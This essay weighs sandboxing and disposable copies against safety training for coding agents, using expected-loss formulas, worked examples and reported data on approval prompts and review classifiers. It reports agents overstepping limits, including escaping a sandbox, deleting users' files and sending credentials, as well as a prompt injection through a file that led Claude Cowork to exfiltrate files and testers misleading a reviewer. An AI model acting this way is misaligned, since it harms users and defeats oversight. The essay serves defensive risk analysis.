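Running the same 300 tasks in disposable copies would show whether test results from copies can be trusted. Suppose the agent deletes something it shouldn't in six of the live tasks and in none of the copies. If it were equally careful in both places, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the tests in copies probably missed a problem. If the rates are similar, the operator has better reason to rely on copies for later versions of the agent.

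OpenAI took a similar step with Astra. After the model passed a set of alignment tests, the company restricted its internal use for an initial period, then made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. Monitors watched its work and alerted people who could stop it. The catalogue trial adds a tested way to undo damage and a matched comparison with copies.

A trial like this should come last, after the agent has done well in simulations, and it can cover only damage that a backup can repair. If the agent sends customers' details to a stranger, restoring the database won't undo the leak. The operator should therefore keep such data out of the trial and continue to test for leaks and unauthorised payments in simulation.

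## Choosing and combining the two for a given system

Operators can add disposable copies today without help from the model's developer. They can also make isolation compulsory for their staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the settings the company uses for its own employees, which allow only read-only mode and a mode that limits writing to chosen folders, so employees can't switch to full access.

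Changing an agent's habits is mostly up to the model's developer, because it requires the model's weights, many training tasks and a lot of computing power. Kovalenko and Redchych retrained a small open model, but few companies would do that to protect one database. An operator can still choose a more careful model and give it a clear written policy.

Retraining affects everyone who uses the model, including people who run it without isolation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission checks. Some of those sessions may run inside a container, but the rest rely mainly on the model's training for protection.

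### Estimating the yearly loss

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An operator can turn this into an expected yearly loss:

L = N · p · (1 − c) · D

N is the number of tasks per year, and p is the chance that a task includes a destructive action. D is the average damage such an action causes when nothing limits it, and c is the share of the expected damage that copies cover. Training lowers p, and copies raise c.

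Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, takes a destructive action in 0.1% of them and causes $20,000 of damage each time. That makes ten destructive actions a year.

| Protection | p | c | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | $200,000 |
| Training that cuts p tenfold | 0.01% | 0 | $20,000 |
| Copies | 0.1% | 0.95 | $10,000 plus running cost |
| Both | 0.01% | 0.95 | $1,000 plus running cost |

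The cost of running the copies can change the ranking. If they cost $15,000 a year, the total is $25,000 with copies alone, which is worse than training alone, and $16,000 with both. Adding copies to a well-trained agent is worthwhile here only if they cost less than $19,000 a year.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Even after 300 trials without a failure, p could be about 1%, which would make the unprotected loss $2 million a year. The damage is easier to guess, using past accidents such as the $10,000 loss that lasertiger reported.

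The last row of the table assumes, perhaps optimistically, that training doesn't change which failures get past the copies. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. If the retrained agent's remaining failures were mostly such workarounds, c might fall to 0.8, and using both methods would leave $4,000 instead of $1,000.

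### If copies make the agent more careless

An agent that usually works in copies may treat a live system as one more copy. Suppose this multiplies p by a factor m. Copies still reduce the loss as long as m(1 − c) is less than 1, or

m < 1 / (1 − c).

With c = 0.95, the break-even factor is 20. The agent would have to take destructive actions in 2% of its tasks, up from 0.1%, before the copies did more harm than good. A running cost of $15,000 lowers the break-even factor to 18.5.

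The security incidents show that a mistaken belief about being in a sandbox can strongly affect some models, but they don't give a value of m for ordinary maintenance work. Two things should keep m low. Extra deletions inside the copy do almost no harm, so m matters only for damage that the copy doesn't cover. And a deployed model doesn't learn from its sessions unless the developer trains on them, so using copies won't make the model more careless over time. The risk comes mainly from what the agent assumes about its surroundings during the current task.

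### When the costliest actions fall outside the copy

An operator can easily overestimate c by counting actions instead of the damage they cause. Suppose an average of 9.5 of the ten destructive actions a year damage files and tables and cost $1,000 each. The other 0.5 are wrong payments or leaks of customer data, which cost $381,000 each. The yearly total is still $200,000.

Copies of the files and tables now cover 95% of the destructive actions but only $9,500 of the damage, so c is 0.0475. The remaining loss is $190,500, whereas training that made every kind of destructive action ten times rarer would leave a loss of $20,000. The break-even factor falls from 20 to 1.05, so a 5% increase in carelessness would cancel the benefit of the copies.

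The operator should therefore estimate the loss from each kind of damage separately and add the results. The largest single loss also matters. Losing $381,000 every two years averages the same as losing $190,500 every year, but a small company might not survive losing $381,000 at once.

### Approval prompts and automatic review

Operators can also have someone check each risky action just before it runs. If the check lets through a share q of the damage, the expected loss becomes N · p · q · (1 − c) · D.

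The usual check is a prompt that asks the user to approve a command. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

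Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on their own company's database, where they might have read the prompts more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes often look reasonable. The earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, but it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

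Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI's equivalent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. The agent carries out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sends 720 to a second agent for review. The reviewer rejects seven, after which the first agent finds a safer method for four and asks the user about the other three. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

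The second agent, the reviewer, has no task to finish, so it has less reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle. But it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. If the user's original files are in a folder where the first agent may write, that agent can delete them without triggering a review. Disposable copies cover this gap well, because the first agent can work on them inside the sandbox while the reviewer checks anything that leaves it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, so review doesn't guarantee security.

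If auto mode's 11% miss rate applied to the illustrative system, auto mode would reduce the unprotected loss from $200,000 to $22,000, about as much as the tenfold improvement in training. Adding copies would reduce the loss to $1,100 plus costs. This assumes that the actions auto mode misses are no more expensive than the ones it blocks.

People seem more useful when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who reject a plan probably just prefer a different one, but the gap suggests an operator should save people's attention for decisions such as promotion.

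### A repository, a database and a payment agent

Suppose an agent does 2,000 tasks a year in one developer's repository, with a 0.1% chance of destroying $2,000 of work each time. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. Giving the agent copies of the code and keeping a backup it can't reach might cut that by 90%, to $400, and would take an afternoon to set up. The developer can't retrain the model and has little reason to wait for a better one.

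A copy of the repository doesn't protect the home directory, where GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, so the developer should also limit which folders the agent's commands can reach. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes tools that leave the agent on the user's Mac but run its commands in a separate Linux system. That system can reach only the folders the user chooses and has no network access by default.

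The basic demonstration gives the sandbox write access to the real project folder, so an agent could still delete everything in it. The developer can avoid this by sharing a separate clone of the repository instead. A worktree is less suitable because it depends on files in the original repository, which the sandbox can't access.

Suppose the agent makes 500 changes a year to a company's production database, again with p = 0.1%, and a destructive action costs $1 million. The expected annual loss is $500,000. If database branches prevent 90% of that loss, the remaining $50,000 comes mostly from bad changes that reach the live database when a branch is promoted.

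Having a person review each change for 20 minutes before promotion would cost about $16,700 a year at $100 an hour. If the reviewer catches 80% of the remaining damage, the review saves $40,000. If the model were ten times as careful, the review would save only $4,000 on average, less than it costs. The company might still keep the review, because its estimate of p is uncertain and a single failure costs $1 million. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even when auto mode is on.

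Copies do much less for an agent that sends payments and email. Suppose it sends 10,000 a year, 0.1% of them are mistakes, and the average mistake costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Copying the company's own records might avoid a tenth of that loss. Cutting the mistake rate tenfold would reduce the loss to $5,000 even without copies, so the operator should focus mostly on choosing a model that rarely makes unauthorised transactions.

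The operator can also reduce D. A payment limit that cuts the average damage from $5,000 to $500 would save as much as the tenfold reduction in p, and the operator can set it the same day. Requiring approval for large payments is practical if there are only a few each week. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval before calling an outside tool labeled as destructive. The operator should check that the payment tool has this label, since Codex may not require approval without it.

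A spending limit doesn't prevent data leaks. The operator can restrict where the agent sends information, but data can still leak through an approved destination. Anthropic describes a case where its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that use any key other than the one it issued for the session.

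### Isolation first or training first?

Advocates of isolation argue that nobody can guarantee what a model will do. *Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* (2026), by the software consultancy Scott Logic, acknowledges that training gives models a strong aversion to destructive acts, but notes that it is neither consistent nor predictable. The paper therefore advises operators to consider what a model could do with its tools.

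In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's study, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He adds that a sandbox doesn't depend on any model's judgement, which he thinks matters most for cheaper models because they make more mistakes and are easier to trick.

One of Anthropic's internal security exercises supports the case for isolation. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking the network connection or keeping the passwords out of Claude's reach would have prevented this. Training an agent not to exceed its instructions would not have helped much, because the harmful step was in the instructions.

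But the people who build the isolation also make mistakes. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got out of their sandbox by combining previously unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox let them use. In Anthropic's incidents, someone had left an internet connection open. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented those incidents, but still concludes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

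Anthropic doesn't treat training as a substitute for isolation. It says that protections in the model will never be fully effective and can't be the only defence, but that systems must rely on them more where isolation is missing. In *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026), OpenAI's Bolin calls training and alignment the foundation and the sandbox an additional protection. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* puts fixed technical controls first and values model safeguards as a further defence.

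Much of this disagreement reflects who is giving the advice. An operator controls the sandbox but not the training, so isolation is the natural place to start. A developer doesn't control the settings of its millions of users, so it can't rely on isolation alone.

After the July incident, OpenAI strengthened both approaches. It tightened isolation and expanded the use of graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

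The incident gave OpenAI a specific reason to reward agents for stopping. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the security test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Better isolation would limit what an agent stuck on an impossible task can reach, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to stop trying.

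The system prompt and the software around the model also made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software, but operators can change both without retraining the model.

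### Do copies weaken the incentive to train for care?

A customer who already uses copies would pay a developer much less for a more careful model, because better training saves that customer less money. In the illustrative system, the tenfold reduction in p saves $180,000 a year without copies but only $9,000 with them.

The developer still has a reason to improve the model as long as some customers don't use copies. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like this one, and three-quarters of them use copies. The better training would save the 1,000 customers a total of about $52 million a year, compared with $180 million if none of them used copies. Customers without copies would receive 87% of the $52 million, but they may be the least likely to demand better training if they haven't thought much about the risk.

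OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests that sandboxes haven't removed the incentive so far. But that incident was public and damaged another company's systems. When an agent deletes a table in a disposable copy, the operator may discard the copy without telling the developer about the mistake. Operators can help by recording destructive actions in copies and reporting them, with private data removed.

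Better training can also encourage people to take more risks. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. If training makes destructive actions ten times rarer and a company then gives the agent access to systems where the damage would be ten times greater, the expected loss does not change. The operator should therefore re-estimate the expected loss before each increase in access.
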